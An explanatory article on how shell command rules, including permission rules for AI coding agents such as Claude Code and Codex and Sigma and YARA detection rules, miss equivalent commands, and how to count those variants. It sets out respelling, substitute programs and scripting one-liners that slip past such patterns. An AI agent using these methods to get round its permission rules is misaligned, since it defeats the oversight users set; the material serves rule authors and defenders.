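# Why pattern rules miss equivalent malicious commands, and how to measure what they cover

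## What a command rule is and when two commands are equivalent

A shell is a program that reads commands as text and starts other programs to carry them out. Administrators, scripts and AI coding agents do much of their work through a shell, and so do intruders who have gained access to a computer. Security tools therefore often screen commands by comparing their text with a list of patterns. Each pattern acts as a rule, which either matches a command or does not. A rule written to recognise known malicious activity is called a signature.

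Whoever writes or reviews a set of rules has to judge whether it will stop, or at least report, a harmful effect such as deleting a file or disclosing its contents. This is difficult because many different commands have the same effect, and whoever wrote a pattern had only some of them in mind.

A harmless command can show the difficulty. Suppose a directory holds a text file called `notes.txt`, containing only the word "hello", and someone submits `cat notes.txt`. According to GNU's *cat* manual page, `cat` copies each file it receives to standard output, normally the screen. Several steps lie between the submitted text and the word on the screen, and a rule can be applied at any of them.

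### From command text to effect

The string `cat notes.txt` is the command text, meaning the command as a person, program or agent submits it, before the shell processes it. This is the earliest form of the command that a rule can check, and permission rules for AI agents usually check this form.

The shell then follows a fixed sequence, which GNU's *Shell Operation* describes for Bash, a widely used shell. It breaks the text into words and operators, using quotation marks to tell which characters belong together, and parses them into commands. Next it performs expansions, which replace shorthand such as variables and filename wildcards with what it stands for. The last part of this step, according to GNU's *Shell Expansions*, is always to remove the quotation marks. The shell then sets up any redirections, which send output to a file or take input from one, and executes the result.

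Next the shell looks for `cat`, first among its functions, then among its built-in commands, and then in the directories listed in the PATH variable. GNU's *Command Search and Execution* describes this order. On a typical Linux machine the search ends at a file such as `/usr/bin/cat`. The shell runs that file through a system call, which is a request from a program to the kernel, the core of the operating system. According to Ubuntu's *execve* manual page, this call takes the program's location, an argument list and a set of environment variables. In the example, the argument list contains `cat` and `notes.txt`; by convention the first entry is the program's own name.

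A rule can also check the argument list, which the tracing tool strace can display. Red Hat's *Understanding system calls on Linux with strace* traces `ls testdir/`, a command that lists a directory. The trace begins with an `execve` call that contains the program's location, `/usr/bin/ls`, followed by the argument list, `["ls", "testdir/"]`. Security logs that record each newly started program contain similar information.

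Once `cat` is running, it makes system calls of its own. *Interlude* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2021) traces the same kind of command on a file containing "hello". The program opened the file for reading and received the number 3, a handle for the open file. It read six bytes through that handle (five letters and an end-of-line marker) and wrote them to handle 1, which is standard output. A second read returned nothing, so the program closed the file. A control at this third point acts on the request to open a particular file, however the command was worded. Sandboxes, which are limits that an operating system enforces on a running process, work at this level. The effect comes last, when "hello" appears on the screen.

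No single point on this path is enough to determine what a command does. The shell removes redirections from the argument list, so `cat notes.txt > copy.txt` gives `cat` the same two arguments as `cat notes.txt`, but the contents go to a new file instead of the screen. A rule that checks only the argument list cannot distinguish the two commands. The command text alone is not enough either, because its effect also depends on the state of the machine. The current directory determines which `notes.txt` the program opens, and if a shell function named `cat` exists, it runs instead of the program.

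### Rules that decide and rules that report

Command rules work in two main settings, and a miss has different consequences in each.

In the first, a rule decides whether a command may run. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, is a current example. A language model proposes shell commands, and the software around the model checks each one before it reaches the shell. A matching rule can allow the command, ask the user, or deny the command. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, even if a later rule is more specific. A broad deny rule therefore overrides a narrow allow rule. The software also has a built-in list of commands, including `cat`, that it treats as read-only and runs without a prompt, although a user can add a rule that asks before running `cat` or denies it.

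Command rules can form a deny-list or an allow-list. A deny-list specifies which commands the system refuses, and leaves unmatched commands to other rules or lets them run. With an allow-list, the system runs only the listed commands and refuses the rest or sends them for review. Most real configurations mix the two, so the consequences of a miss depend on what the system does with a command that no rule matches. If it asks a person by default, they can still notice a harmful command that a deny rule missed. If it runs the command by default, the command takes effect immediately, and any disclosure it causes is irreversible.

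UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides, gives an example of the riskier default. The instructor's own configuration allows every shell command except those matched by about twenty deny rules against well-known disasters. The slides describe such rules as guardrails against accidents and tell students not to start from this configuration, because a deny-list cannot block a command it does not match. The instructor relies instead on committing and pushing everything that matters, so that a copy survives elsewhere. This is reasonable protection against accidental deletion, but it does not prevent a command from disclosing data.

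A miss is less harmful for an allow-list. If the list doesn't recognize the form of a harmless command, the user gets a prompt or a refusal. This wastes time, and people who see too many prompts start approving them without reading. Matching too much is more dangerous. A rule that permits `cat` followed by anything will allow a command that displays a private diary as well as one that displays `notes.txt`.

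In the second setting, the command has already run, and rules search the records it left behind. Organisations collect these records from computers across a network in security information and event management (SIEM) systems, which alert human analysts when a rule matches. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) examined rules from Sigma, a large public collection written for these systems, concentrating on the most common type, rules about newly started programs on Windows. Of the search expressions in those rules, 45% applied to the full command line and another 29% to the location of the program file. This kind of monitoring therefore also depends heavily on text, but the text is recorded late in the path. The researchers point out that the operating system logs these events immediately before or after it acts, and by then most disguises must have been resolved for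 the system to be able to carry out the action.

A match in this setting raises an alert but doesn't block the command, so its value depends on what people do next. Uetz and colleagues describe detection as a precondition for any reaction, such as stopping an attack, working out its impact or tracing who was behind it. When every rule misses, no alert appears and the intruder carries on. Analysts also see no alerts when there is no attack, so they have no reason to suspect the rules. Unlike a check before execution, monitoring can still find the event later with a better rule if the system has kept the record, though the damage may be done by then.

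Like deny-lists, these rule sets describe bad activity and don't flag anything else. An allow-list for a whole company's logs would have to describe everything its staff legitimately do.

### Equivalent for what?

Two commands are equivalent for an effect *E* in a machine state *s* if each brings about *E* when someone submits it in *s*. The effect might be "the contents of `notes.txt` appear on the screen". The state consists of the machine's current directory, files, installed programs and shell settings. Let *V* be the set of all command texts that bring about *E* in *s*; each member of *V* is a variant. Equivalent commands may differ in everything else, including their speed, the programs they start and the traces they leave.

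The table compares five commands on two effects. It assumes the ordinary versions of `cat` and `tail` and a screen attached to standard output.

| Command text | Argument list | The file's contents appear on the screen | The screen shows the contents and nothing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cat notes.txt` | `cat`, `notes.txt` | yes | yes |
| `cat "notes.txt"` | `cat`, `notes.txt` | yes | yes |
| `cat -n notes.txt` | `cat`, `-n`, `notes.txt` | yes | no, line numbers appear too |
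| `tail -n +1 notes.txt` | `tail`, `-n`, `+1`, `notes.txt` | yes | yes |
| `cat notes.txt > copy.txt` | `cat`, `notes.txt` | no | no |

Four of the commands are equivalent under the looser description of the effect, and three under the stricter one. In general, the more detail an author includes in the description, the fewer variants the effect has. The looser description suits someone worried about disclosure, because a secret printed with line numbers is still disclosed. That person would probably loosen it further, to "the contents leave the file", which would also cover the fifth command.

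The second row is a spelling of the first. A spelling runs the same program with arguments that mean the same thing but are written differently. Here the shell strips the quotation marks before the program starts, as GNU's *Quote Removal* describes, so `cat` receives the same two arguments in both cases. Other differences remain when the program starts. For example, `-n` and `--number` reach `cat` as different strings, and `cat` treats both as the option to number lines. A rule that checks the argument list therefore needs no special handling for the quotation marks, but it must include both forms of the option.

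The fourth row is a substitute, a variant that achieves the same effect through a different program. `tail` normally prints the last ten lines of a file. With the option `-n +NUM`, according to Arch Linux's *tail* manual page, it skips the first NUM − 1 lines and prints the rest, so setting NUM to 1 prints the whole file. The word `cat` does not appear in the command text or the argument list. The two programs are not fully equivalent, because when given two files, `tail` prints a header with the file's name above each, in the form shown in GNU's *tail*, while `cat` runs the contents together. An author would need to distinguish the programs in that case only if the exact output matters, rather than just the disclosure of the files' contents.

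Software manuals use the word "equivalent" in the same relative way. Bash lets a user insert the output of one command into another, so `$(cat file)` inserts the contents of a file. GNU's *Command Substitution* recommends replacing it with "the equivalent but faster `$(< file)`". Both forms pass the same contents to the surrounding command, but they differ in speed, and only the first contains `cat`.

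A rule author needs different knowledge to find spellings than to find substitutes. They can work out the spellings of a `cat` command by studying how the shell reads text and how `cat` reads its options. To find the substitutes, they need to know every other program on the machine that can open a file and print it, including any installed scripting language, and that set can change whenever someone installs new software.

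### The gap between text and effect

Let *M* be the set of command texts that a rule set matches. The rules' author wants *M* to contain every text in *V* and no harmless ones. A text in *V* but not in *M* is a miss, and a harmless text in *M* is a false alarm. A rule defines *M* by characters, for instance "begins with `cat`, then a space", but whether a text belongs to *V* depends on what happens when it runs on a machine. `cat notes.txt` and `tail -n +1 notes.txt` both print all of `notes.txt`, but their characters don't show that they are equivalent. A pattern accounts for such equivalences only as far as its author knew them and wrote them down.

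According to Uetz and colleagues, rules commonly fall short because the author either tailored the rule to one concrete attack without foreseeing variations, or foresaw them but found that matching them all would make the rule too complex or too slow to run. An attacker may rewrite a command on purpose to avoid a match, and public rules make this easier because the attacker can test commands against them. A rule can also miss a command by accident, when someone who has never heard of the rule types the arguments in another way or a coding agent phrases the command unusually. Anthropic describes a deny or ask rule for shell commands as covering the form that its model usually produces, and warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

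Uetz and colleagues tried to perform the action behind each of 292 Sigma rules without triggering an alert. They succeeded completely for 110 rules and partly for another 19, or 44% in total. For 51 more, they thought it might be possible but could not confirm it, so 44% is a lower bound for that set of rules, which dates from February 2021. The figure counts every rule with at least one known miss equally, whether the rule misses a single rare spelling or nearly everything. Someone deciding whether to rely on a rule set also needs to know how much its rules miss.

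## Writing a rule: how each language matches text

A rule author must use the language the screening tool accepts, and these languages differ in how many variants a single rule can describe. The simplest compares one whole string with another. Others let parts of the string vary, and rules for security logs combine several tests on separate parts of a record.

### Exact strings, prefixes and wildcards

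The table shows four forms of text rule, from least to most expressive. The files are ordinary text files in the current directory. Each command in the last column displays the same output as one of the commands in the column before it.

| Form | Rule | Two commands it matches | An equivalent it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | `cat notes.txt`, compared with the argument list | `cat notes.txt`, `cat "notes.txt"` | `cat ./notes.txt` |
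| Prefix | begins with `head -n 5` | `head -n 5 notes.txt`, `head -n 5 todo.txt` | `head --lines=5 notes.txt` |
| Wildcard | `cat *.txt` | `cat notes.txt`, `cat -n notes.txt` | `cat "notes.txt"` |
| Regular expression | `^cat +(-n +)?notes\.txt$` | `cat notes.txt`, `cat -n notes.txt` | `cat --number notes.txt` |

An exact rule matches when two strings are identical. It covers only one variant when it checks the command text, so an extra space causes a miss. If it checks the argument list instead, it covers every command text that the shell turns into that list, including the version with quotation marks. The rule still misses `./notes.txt`. The `./` refers to the current directory, so the path leads to the same file, but the argument is a different string.

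A prefix rule compares only the beginning of the command. If it compares characters, the rule `head -n 5` also matches `head -n 50 notes.txt`, which prints up to fifty lines. A prefix rule on the argument list avoids this because it compares whole arguments, or tokens, and `50` is a different token from `5`. Neither version matches `head --lines=5`, which uses the long form of the same option.

In a wildcard rule, an asterisk stands for any run of characters, including none. The remaining pieces of the rule must appear in order, with the first at the start of the text and the last at the end. The rule `cat *.txt` misses the command with quotation marks because that text ends in a quotation mark, not in `.txt`. The rule also matches `cat diary.doc notes.txt` because its asterisk covers spaces, so an allow rule in this form would let that command display the diary. In a shell filename pattern,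 an asterisk stands only for part of a single filename.

### Regular expressions

A regular expression, or regex, describes a set of strings built from single characters. Liu, Çakar and colleagues (2026) list the basic operations in *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences*. Concatenation puts one part after another, alternation (`|`) accepts either of two parts, and repetition (`*`) accepts a part any number of times, including none. Other symbols are abbreviations, such as `+` for one or more repetitions and `?` for an optional part. The regex in the table therefore accepts any number of spaces after `cat`, with or without the option `-n`. A plain full stop matches any character, so the regex uses `\.` to match an actual full stop.

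Every regex built from these operations is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a text one character at a time. To define an automaton, one lists its states, the characters it can read, the transitions between states, a starting state and the accepting states. Liu and colleagues use the regex `a(b*)c` as an example. Let its states be 0, 1 and 2, with 0 as the start and 2 as the only accepting state. The transitions are

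δ(0, a) = 1, δ(1, b) = 1, δ(1, c) = 2,

where δ(0, a) = 1 means that reading `a` in state 0 leads to state 1. On the text `abbc`, the automaton goes through states 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2, and accepts. On `abb` it ends in state 1, which is not an accepting state. On `abd` it has no transition for the `d`. Neither text matches.

The regex in the table works in the same way, with more states. After reading `cat` and a space, the automaton stays in one state while it reads any further spaces. From there, a hyphen leads towards `-n` and the letter `n` leads towards `notes.txt`. On `cat --number notes.txt`, it fails at the sixth character, the second hyphen, because it can only accept `n` after the first hyphen. Replacing `-n` with `(-n|--number)` fixes this miss by adding a branch to the automaton. The automaton's only memory is its current state, which limits what such a regex can describe.

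The anchors `^` and `$` tie a match to the beginning and end of the text. Without them, a regex search succeeds if the pattern occurs anywhere. An unanchored search for `cat notes\.txt` matches `echo "cat notes.txt"`, which only prints those words, and `cat notes.txt diary.txt`, which also displays a second file. The first match is a false alarm if the pattern is in a deny rule, and the second allows a command the author might not have intended if it is in an allow rule. Anchoring the pattern at both ends prevents both matches, but the rule then also misses `cat notes.txt; date`, which displays the file and then the date.

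### Why some patterns are slow

Some regexes allow more than one path through the automaton. In `a*a*`, an `a` can belong to either the first repetition or the second. *SoK* (Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues, 2024), a review of research and software on slow regexes, describes two ways regex engines handle this. Thompson's algorithm, from 1968, tracks every state the automaton could be in and updates that set with each character. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the text. Spencer's algorithm, from 1994, follows one path and goes back to try another if the first fails. This method, called backtracking, can take exponential time on some patterns.

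Suppose a rule requires a text to consist entirely of the letter `a`, and the text is thirty `a`s followed by a `b`. The text doesn't match, but a backtracking engine without safeguards rejects it only after trying every alternative. If the rule is written as `a*a*`, each alternative is a pair of stopping points, one for each repetition. For *n* `a`s there are (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2 pairs, or 496 for thirty. If the rule is written as `(aa*)*`, the engine can split the run into any number of groups. The number of alternatives is then 2ⁿ, which doubles with each additional `a` and exceeds a billion for thirty.

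Cox (2007), in *Regular Expression Matching Can Be Simple And Fast*, found that Perl's engine at the time could take over sixty seconds to match a pattern of *n* optional `a`s followed by *n* required ones against a string of `a`s. Liu and colleagues cite two outages caused by slow regexes: a 34-minute outage at Stack Overflow in 2016 and a 27-minute global outage at Cloudflare in 2019. According to Bhuiyan and colleagues, neither involved an attacker.

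Developers have since added defences to some engines, but not all. In the review by Bhuiyan and colleagues, Rust and Go used Thompson's method, and Ruby had begun to store intermediate results by default to avoid repeating work. Node.js and .NET offered engines that don't backtrack, but these were off by default. Python had no built-in defence. Some engines instead limit the time or the number of steps. An engine that reaches such a limit stops without a result, and if the screening tool treats this as "no match", it can miss a command that the rule would have matched.

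Some regex engines still use backtracking partly because it supports backreferences, which match a repeat of text that an earlier part of the regex matched. For example, `^cp ([a-z.]+) \1$` matches a copy command only if both filenames are the same. Few security rules seem to need backreferences. Liu and colleagues counted 11,385 distinct regexes in the registered rules of Snort, a system that searches network traffic for intrusions, in November 2025. Only 278, or 2.4%, used backreferences. Snort applies its regexes to every packet it inspects, so speed matters more there than in a tool that checks one command at a time.

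### Two agent systems

Claude Code matches wildcard rules against the whole command text, so its patterns are anchored at both ends. The configuration below is shortened from an example in Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. `Bash(...)` marks a rule for shell commands. The program `npm` runs a software project's scripts, and `git` manages versions of its files.

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm run *)", "Bash(git * main)"],
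    "deny": ["Bash(git push *)"]
  }
}
```

With these rules, `npm run build` runs without a prompt. The command `git push origin main`, which sends changes to a server, matches both an allow rule and a deny rule. The asterisk in the allow rule `git * main` covers `push origin`, but the software checks deny rules first, so it blocks the command. Swapping the order of the two lists in the file would not change the result.

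Before matching, Claude Code splits a compound command at operators such as `&&`, which runs a second command if the first succeeds. A deny rule blocks the whole command if it matches any part, but the command runs without a prompt only if every part is allowed. Claude Code blocks `npm run build && git push origin main` because a deny rule matches the second part. In Manual mode, it prompts before running `npm run build && make docs` because no rule covers `make docs`.

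An allow rule can easily permit more than its author intended. Someone might write `git * main` to allow `git log --oneline main`, which lists past changes, but the rule also permits `git merge main`, which alters the current branch. Anthropic now advises putting the asterisk after the subcommand, the word that determines what the program does, and the software warns at startup about allow rules that put it earlier.

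A space before the asterisk also changes what a rule matches. `Bash(ls *)` matches `ls -la` and plain `ls`, but not `lsof`, a different program that lists open files. `Bash(ls*)` matches all three. The space and final asterisk are optional only if that asterisk is the rule's only wildcard, so `Bash(* --help *)` matches `npm --help x` but not `npm --help`.

Anthropic calls patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments "fragile". Its example is a rule intended to limit `curl`, a program that fetches web addresses, to addresses that begin with `http://github.com/`. The rule fails to match if the address begins with `https` or if an option comes before the address. In an allow rule, a missed match usually causes an unnecessary prompt. In a deny rule, the same pattern would not block those requests, and whether they ran would depend on other rules and settings.

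Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compares argument lists instead of command text. Its rules control which commands may run outside its sandbox. The pattern in a rule is a list of tokens, and Codex checks whether the command's argument list begins with them. OpenAI's *Rules* illustrates this with `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, and its command for viewing a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project. In shortened form, the rule is:

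```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", "view"],
    decision = "prompt",
    match = ["gh pr view 7888"],
    not_match = ["gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888"],
)
```

The rule matches `gh pr view 7888` and `gh pr view --repo openai/codex` because both begin with the tokens `gh`, `pr` and `view`. It doesn't match `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, although this command also views pull request 7888, because the third token is `--repo`, the option that names the project, instead of `view`. Comparing tokens instead of characters prevents differences in quotation marks and spacing from affecting the match, but the order of the tokens still matters.

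A pattern can list alternatives for one position. For example, OpenAI (2026) published a rule from its own use of Codex that allows `["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]]`, which matches commands that begin with `gh pr view` or `gh pr list`. Each alternative is a literal string, and the documented elements don't include a wildcard for "any options".

When several rules match, Codex applies the strictest decision, so `forbidden` overrides `prompt` and `prompt` overrides `allow`. Claude Code's order produces the same ranking, so in both systems an author has to narrow a broad prohibition to make an exception to it. Codex splits simple chains of commands before it applies the rules, but treats scripts with more advanced shell features as a single invocation.

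### Rules on log fields and file contents

Sigma rules match records of events instead of a command awaiting permission. Each record has named fields, such as the location of the program file and the full command line. SigmaHQ, the project that maintains the format and a collection of more than 3,000 rules, designed it so that analysts can share rules between SIEM products. A converter translates each rule into the query language of a particular product. The following rule reports uses of `cat` on `notes.txt`, except by an account named `backup`:

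```yaml
logsource:
  category: process_creation
  product: linux
detection:
  selection:
    Image|endswith: '/cat'
    CommandLine|contains: 'notes.txt'
  filter:
    User: 'backup'
  condition: selection and not filter
```

The `logsource` part selects records of newly started programs on Linux. Under `selection`, the program's path must end in `/cat` and the command line must contain `notes.txt`. SigmaHQ's *Sigma Rules* states that all the field tests in a block must hold, while a list requires only one of its items to match. Replacing `'/cat'` with a list of `'/cat'` and `'/tail'` would therefore make the rule accept either program. The final line combines the blocks with Boolean logic, and `not filter` excludes records from the `backup` account.

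The rule matches if another user runs `cat notes.txt` or `cat -n notes.txt`. It misses `tail -n +1 notes.txt` because the program's path ends in `/tail`, not `/cat`. The `contains` test still matches when the command includes options or the file's full path, but it also matches inside longer filenames, so `cat oldnotes.txt` causes a false alarm.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, explain that a Sigma rule tests each record separately. If someone runs `cp notes.txt copy.txt` and then `cat copy.txt`, the contents of `notes.txt` appear on the screen, but neither record matches the rule because the first has the wrong program and the second has the wrong filename. In August 2024, version 2.0 of the Sigma specification added correlation rules, which relate several events.

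Rule authors add exclusions to silence false alarms, but each exclusion also narrows what the rule can detect. Across nine years of changes to SigmaHQ's rules, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that authors added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions remain in force after three years. For 64.1% of the exclusions based on a file path, a user without special privileges could make a process match by choosing a suitable filename. An exclusion for a program in a protected system directory is safer, because placing a file there requires those privileges.

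YARA rules search file contents or the memory of a running process. Someone reviewing a collection of shell scripts could use this rule to find those that display `notes.txt`:

```
rule reads_notes {
    strings:
        $program = "cat "
        $file = "notes.txt"
    condition:
        $program and $file
}
```

According to VirusTotal's *Anatomy of a rule*, the `strings` section defines patterns as plain text, raw bytes or regexes, and the `condition` section combines them with Boolean logic. Each pattern counts as true if it occurs anywhere in the scanned data. The rule therefore matches scripts that contain `cat notes.txt` or `cat -n notes.txt`. It misses a script with `cat notes.*`, even if `notes.txt` is the only matching file, because the shell expands the name only when the script runs.

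The condition doesn't require the patterns to be close together or in a particular order. A script with the comment "the cat ate notes.txt" would match, even if it never opened the file. The rule's author could avoid this by replacing the two strings with one regex for the whole command, but the rule would then miss more malicious commands. A YARA match also shows only that the file contains certain text, not that anyone has run it.

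### What the author has to choose

If the tool offers a choice, the rule's author first decides whether to match the command text, the argument list or log fields. A rule on command text has to allow for differences in quotation marks and spacing that no longer matter in the argument list. A rule on log fields can test the program separately from its arguments, so an option before the filename need not cause a miss. `cat` and `tail` look different in all three representations, so the author still has to list substitute commands.

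How tightly a rule should match depends on what a match leads to. For an allow rule, an exact command or a long prefix is safer, because a command it misses usually only triggers a prompt. A deny rule or an alert needs to be broader, within the number of false alarms that users or analysts will tolerate. Rules that the software drafts need the same scrutiny. In Claude Code, a user who approves `npm test` can choose not to be asked again for `npm test *`, which covers any arguments that follow. Codex can also propose prefix rules, and OpenAI advises users to review them carefully before accepting.

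The author also has to choose examples to store as tests. In Codex, these go in the `match` and `not_match` fields, and the software checks them when it loads the rules, so an edit that breaks an example comes to light before the rule takes effect. The command `codex execpolicy check` reports the decision for any other command an author wants to try. For a rule that prompts before `cat` displays `notes.txt`, a useful set of examples might be:

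| Command text | Wanted result | Reason for storing it |
|---|---|---|
| `cat notes.txt` | match | the ordinary form |
| `cat "notes.txt"` | match | quotation marks |
| `cat -n notes.txt` | match | an option before the filename |
| `cat todo.txt` | no match | a different file |
| `echo "cat notes.txt"` | no match | the text mentions the command but doesn't run it |
| `tail -n +1 notes.txt` | no match, known miss | a substitute that needs its own rule |

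The last row needs its own label because the rule should match the `tail` command but doesn't, whereas it correctly leaves `cat todo.txt` unmatched. OpenAI's `gh pr view` example lists the command with the earlier `--repo` option under `not_match`, with a comment that the pattern must be an exact prefix. Such a comment keeps later readers from mistaking a limitation of prefix matching for a deliberate exception, and reviewers can then check whether another rule covers the missing form.

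## Counting the variants of one command

Stored examples test only the variants that a rule's author thought of. To estimate how many others exist, the author needs to know where variants come from and how those sources combine. Even a short, harmless command has millions of variants, although people would type only a few of them.

### Five ways to respell a command

Uetz and colleagues used only five kinds of change to build all 512 variants that got past Sigma rules. Each produces a different spelling of the same command. The table illustrates each kind of change with GNU `sort`, which prints the lines of a text file in order.

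| Class | What the change does | One spelling | Another spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | adds characters that the shell or the program ignores | `sort names.txt` | `sort "names.txt"` |
| Substitution | exchanges a character or argument for a synonym | `sort -r names.txt` | `sort --reverse names.txt` |
| Omission | leaves out characters that the program doesn't need | `sort --reverse names.txt` | `sort --rev names.txt` |
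| Reordering | moves the arguments | `sort -r names.txt` | `sort names.txt -r` |
| Recoding | writes a value in another notation | `sort -S 1M names.txt` | `sort -S 1024K names.txt` |

In `sort`, `-r` reverses the order and `-S` sets how much memory the program uses, where 1M equals 1024K. Substitution in this sense stays within one program, so it doesn't produce a substitute.

On Linux, insertion usually leaves the argument list unchanged. On Windows, where Uetz and colleagues ran their tests, a program receives its arguments as a single string and splits the string itself. Quotation marks therefore appear in the log and can cause a rule that searches it to miss a command. The argument lists in the table's other four rows differ on Linux too.

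The researchers found these kinds of change while trying to repeat an action with an altered command line. The kinds don't include switching to a different program or using a value that doesn't exist until the command runs.

### Substitute programs and run-time values

On Linux, `whoami` and `id -un` both print the current user's name, but inserting, omitting or reordering characters can't turn one into the other.

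A value can be missing from the command text because the shell has yet to work it out. The command `date +%A` prints the day of the week, so on a Monday the shell turns `sort "$(date +%A).txt"` into `sort Monday.txt`. The filename appears in the argument list but not in the command text. Similarly, `sort "$list"` sorts whichever file the variable `list` names at that moment. Such a command is a variant only in some states of the machine. For example, the command with `date` is equivalent to `sort Monday.txt` only on Mondays.

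Some values don't appear in the argument list. In `sort < names.txt`, the filename is part of a redirection, so `sort` doesn't receive it. In `sort --files0-from=list.txt`, the program reads the names of its input files from `list.txt`. A rule that searches the argument list for `names.txt` misses both commands, even if both sort that file.

### A full count for `sort -r -u names.txt`

The command `sort -r -u names.txt` prints the lines of `names.txt` in reverse sorted order, without duplicates. How many spellings print exactly this output on the screen when run in Bash? The answer below assumes default settings and GNU `sort` 9.11, whose options appear in Haertel and Eggert's *sort(1)* (2026).

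According to GNU's *Common options*, options and operands (arguments such as filenames) can normally appear in any order, so `sort names.txt -u -r` does the same as the original. The words `-r`, `-u` and `names.txt` can all move. There are three choices for the first word, two for the second and one for the last, which gives 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders.

Each option also has a long form, `--reverse` or `--unique`, and most GNU programs accept any unambiguous abbreviation of a long option. `--r` is ambiguous because it could also mean `--random-sort` or `--random-source`. No other option begins with `re`, so `sort` accepts six long forms: `--re`, `--rev`, `--reve`, `--rever`, `--revers` and `--reverse`. `--unique` is the only option that begins with `u`, so it also has six, from `--u` to `--unique`. With the short form, there are seven ways to write each option. The user can combine any form of one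 option with any form of the other, in any order, which gives 6 × 7 × 7 = 294 spellings.

Short options can also share a hyphen. GNU's *Argument Syntax* gives `-abc` as equivalent to `-a -b -c`. Neither `-r` nor `-u` takes an argument, so a user can write `-ru` or `-ur` before or after the filename. These four extra spellings bring the total to 298.

All 298 spellings produce different argument lists. The last step changes only the command text. GNU's *Escape Character* explains that in Bash, a backslash outside quotation marks preserves the literal value of the next character. An ordinary letter has no special meaning to lose, so `so\rt` still runs `sort`. The words `sort` and `names.txt` have 4 + 9 = 13 characters, and the user can write each one with or without a backslash before it. That gives 2¹³ = 8,192 versions of each of the 298 spellings, or 298 × 8,192 = 2,441,216 command texts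 in total.

That total depends on the assumptions. The table shows how it changes when one of them does.

| Assumption | Different argument lists | Different command texts |
|---|---|---|
| As counted above | 298 | 2,441,216 |
| Options must come before the filename | 100 | 819,200 |
| An alias changes what plain `sort` does | 298 | 2,288,640 |
| The user may also escape the characters of the options | 298 | 25,269,108,736 |

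If the environment variable POSIXLY_CORRECT is set, options must come first. That leaves only two orders, so the number of argument lists falls to 2 × 7 × 7 + 2 = 100.

An alias is a replacement that a user defines for the first word of a command. According to GNU, Bash looks for an alias only if that word is unquoted, and a backslash counts as quoting. If a user aliases `sort` to a version that ignores case, plain `sort` runs that version, but the 15 forms with at least one backslash still give the original output.

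The last row adds one more choice, escaped characters, and the total rises above 25 billion. There are then 1,012 ways to write `-r` and its long forms, and 508 ways to write `-u` and its long forms. That total still omits the full path `/usr/bin/sort`, the filename `./names.txt`, and the option `-k 1r`, which also sorts whole lines in reverse. Any count of variants is therefore a lower limit that depends on which changes someone decided to count.

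### When choices multiply

The same arithmetic works for any command. When someone can make each choice without restricting the others, the numbers of possibilities multiply. Take a command with *k* words that can move freely, *m* arguments with *f*₁, *f*₂, …, *f*ₘ forms, and *n* characters with two forms each. The number of spellings is

*N* = *k*! × *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ × 2ⁿ,

where *k*! stands for *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1. If one choice rules out another, the cases need separate counts, which are then added. This is why the bundled options contributed 4 by addition. In `-ru`, the two options form one word, so their long forms are no longer available and the filename can't come between them.

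An option and its argument count as one movable unit. In GNU's example `sort -r passwd -t :`, the colon is the argument to `-t` and has to stay right after it. Words don't count as movable if their order affects the result. For example, `cat a.txt b.txt` and `cat b.txt a.txt` print the same two files in different orders.

Both *k*! and 2ⁿ grow quickly. Going from three movable words to six raises the number of orders from 6 to 720, and ten more characters that can take a backslash multiply the total by 1,024. Capital letters also multiply the variants on Windows, where the command prompt ignores case. The command `dir`, which lists a directory, can be written in 2³ = 8 ways by changing case alone. In *Command-line Obfuscation Detection using Small Language Models*, Outrata, Polak and Kopp (2024) list case changes, extra spaces and ignored characters among the techniques that attackers use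 to avoid signatures. They write that combining the techniques gives "endless possibilities".

A command has infinitely many variants if part of it can repeat any number of times without changing what the command does. Bash separates words at blanks, which GNU defines as spaces or tabs, and extra blanks don't create extra arguments. The command `sort -r -u names.txt` has three gaps between words. A gap that can hold up to *b* blanks has 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵇ = 2ᵇ⁺¹ − 2 forms. Even with at most three blanks per gap, there are 14 forms for each gap and 14³ = 2,744 for the three together.

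A rule on the argument list avoids this problem, but arguments can also contain repetition. The paths `./names.txt`, `././names.txt` and `./././names.txt` all lead to the same file, but the program receives each as a different string. Real machines limit path length, so the set of such paths is finite in practice, but it is too large to list.

A short rule can match a large or even infinite set of variants. The regex `sort +-r` allows any number of spaces, and `--re(v(e(r(se?)?)?)?)?` matches all six long forms of `--reverse`. The length of a rule depends mainly on how many kinds of choice it has to allow for, and an author who knows about a choice can often describe all its results compactly. Reordering is harder to handle. To accept *k* different words in any order, a finite automaton has to keep track of which words it has already read, and there are 2ᵏ possible sets of them. Ten words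 require more than a thousand states. A rule that tests for each argument separately, as a Sigma rule can, avoids this growth.

### Why substitutes are harder to cover than spellings

All the spellings of `sort -r -u names.txt` run `sort`. A rule author who cares enough about the command's effect can write a rule on log fields that matches every start of `sort`, whatever its arguments, but it will also match every harmless use.

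That approach doesn't work for substitutes. `whoami` and `id -un` run different programs and have no word in common, so a rule for one won't match the other. When the effect concerns a particular file, the rule's author may be able to search for the filename. This is often the best option available, but a command can use a file whose name never appears in its argument list, as in `sort < names.txt`.

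A general-purpose scripting language makes the problem much larger. On a machine with Python, the following command prints the same list as `sort -r -u names.txt`, provided that the file contains ordinary names and `sort` compares lines by their byte values:

```
python3 -c 'print(*sorted(set(open("names.txt").read().splitlines()), reverse=True), sep="\n")'
```

The program reads the file, splits it into lines, discards duplicates and prints the rest in reverse order. Another version might store the lines in a variable first, or write out a sorting procedure instead of using Python's `sorted` function. Changing only the variable names gives infinitely many versions. The filename is the only text left from the original command, and a Python program can assemble it from pieces while it runs.

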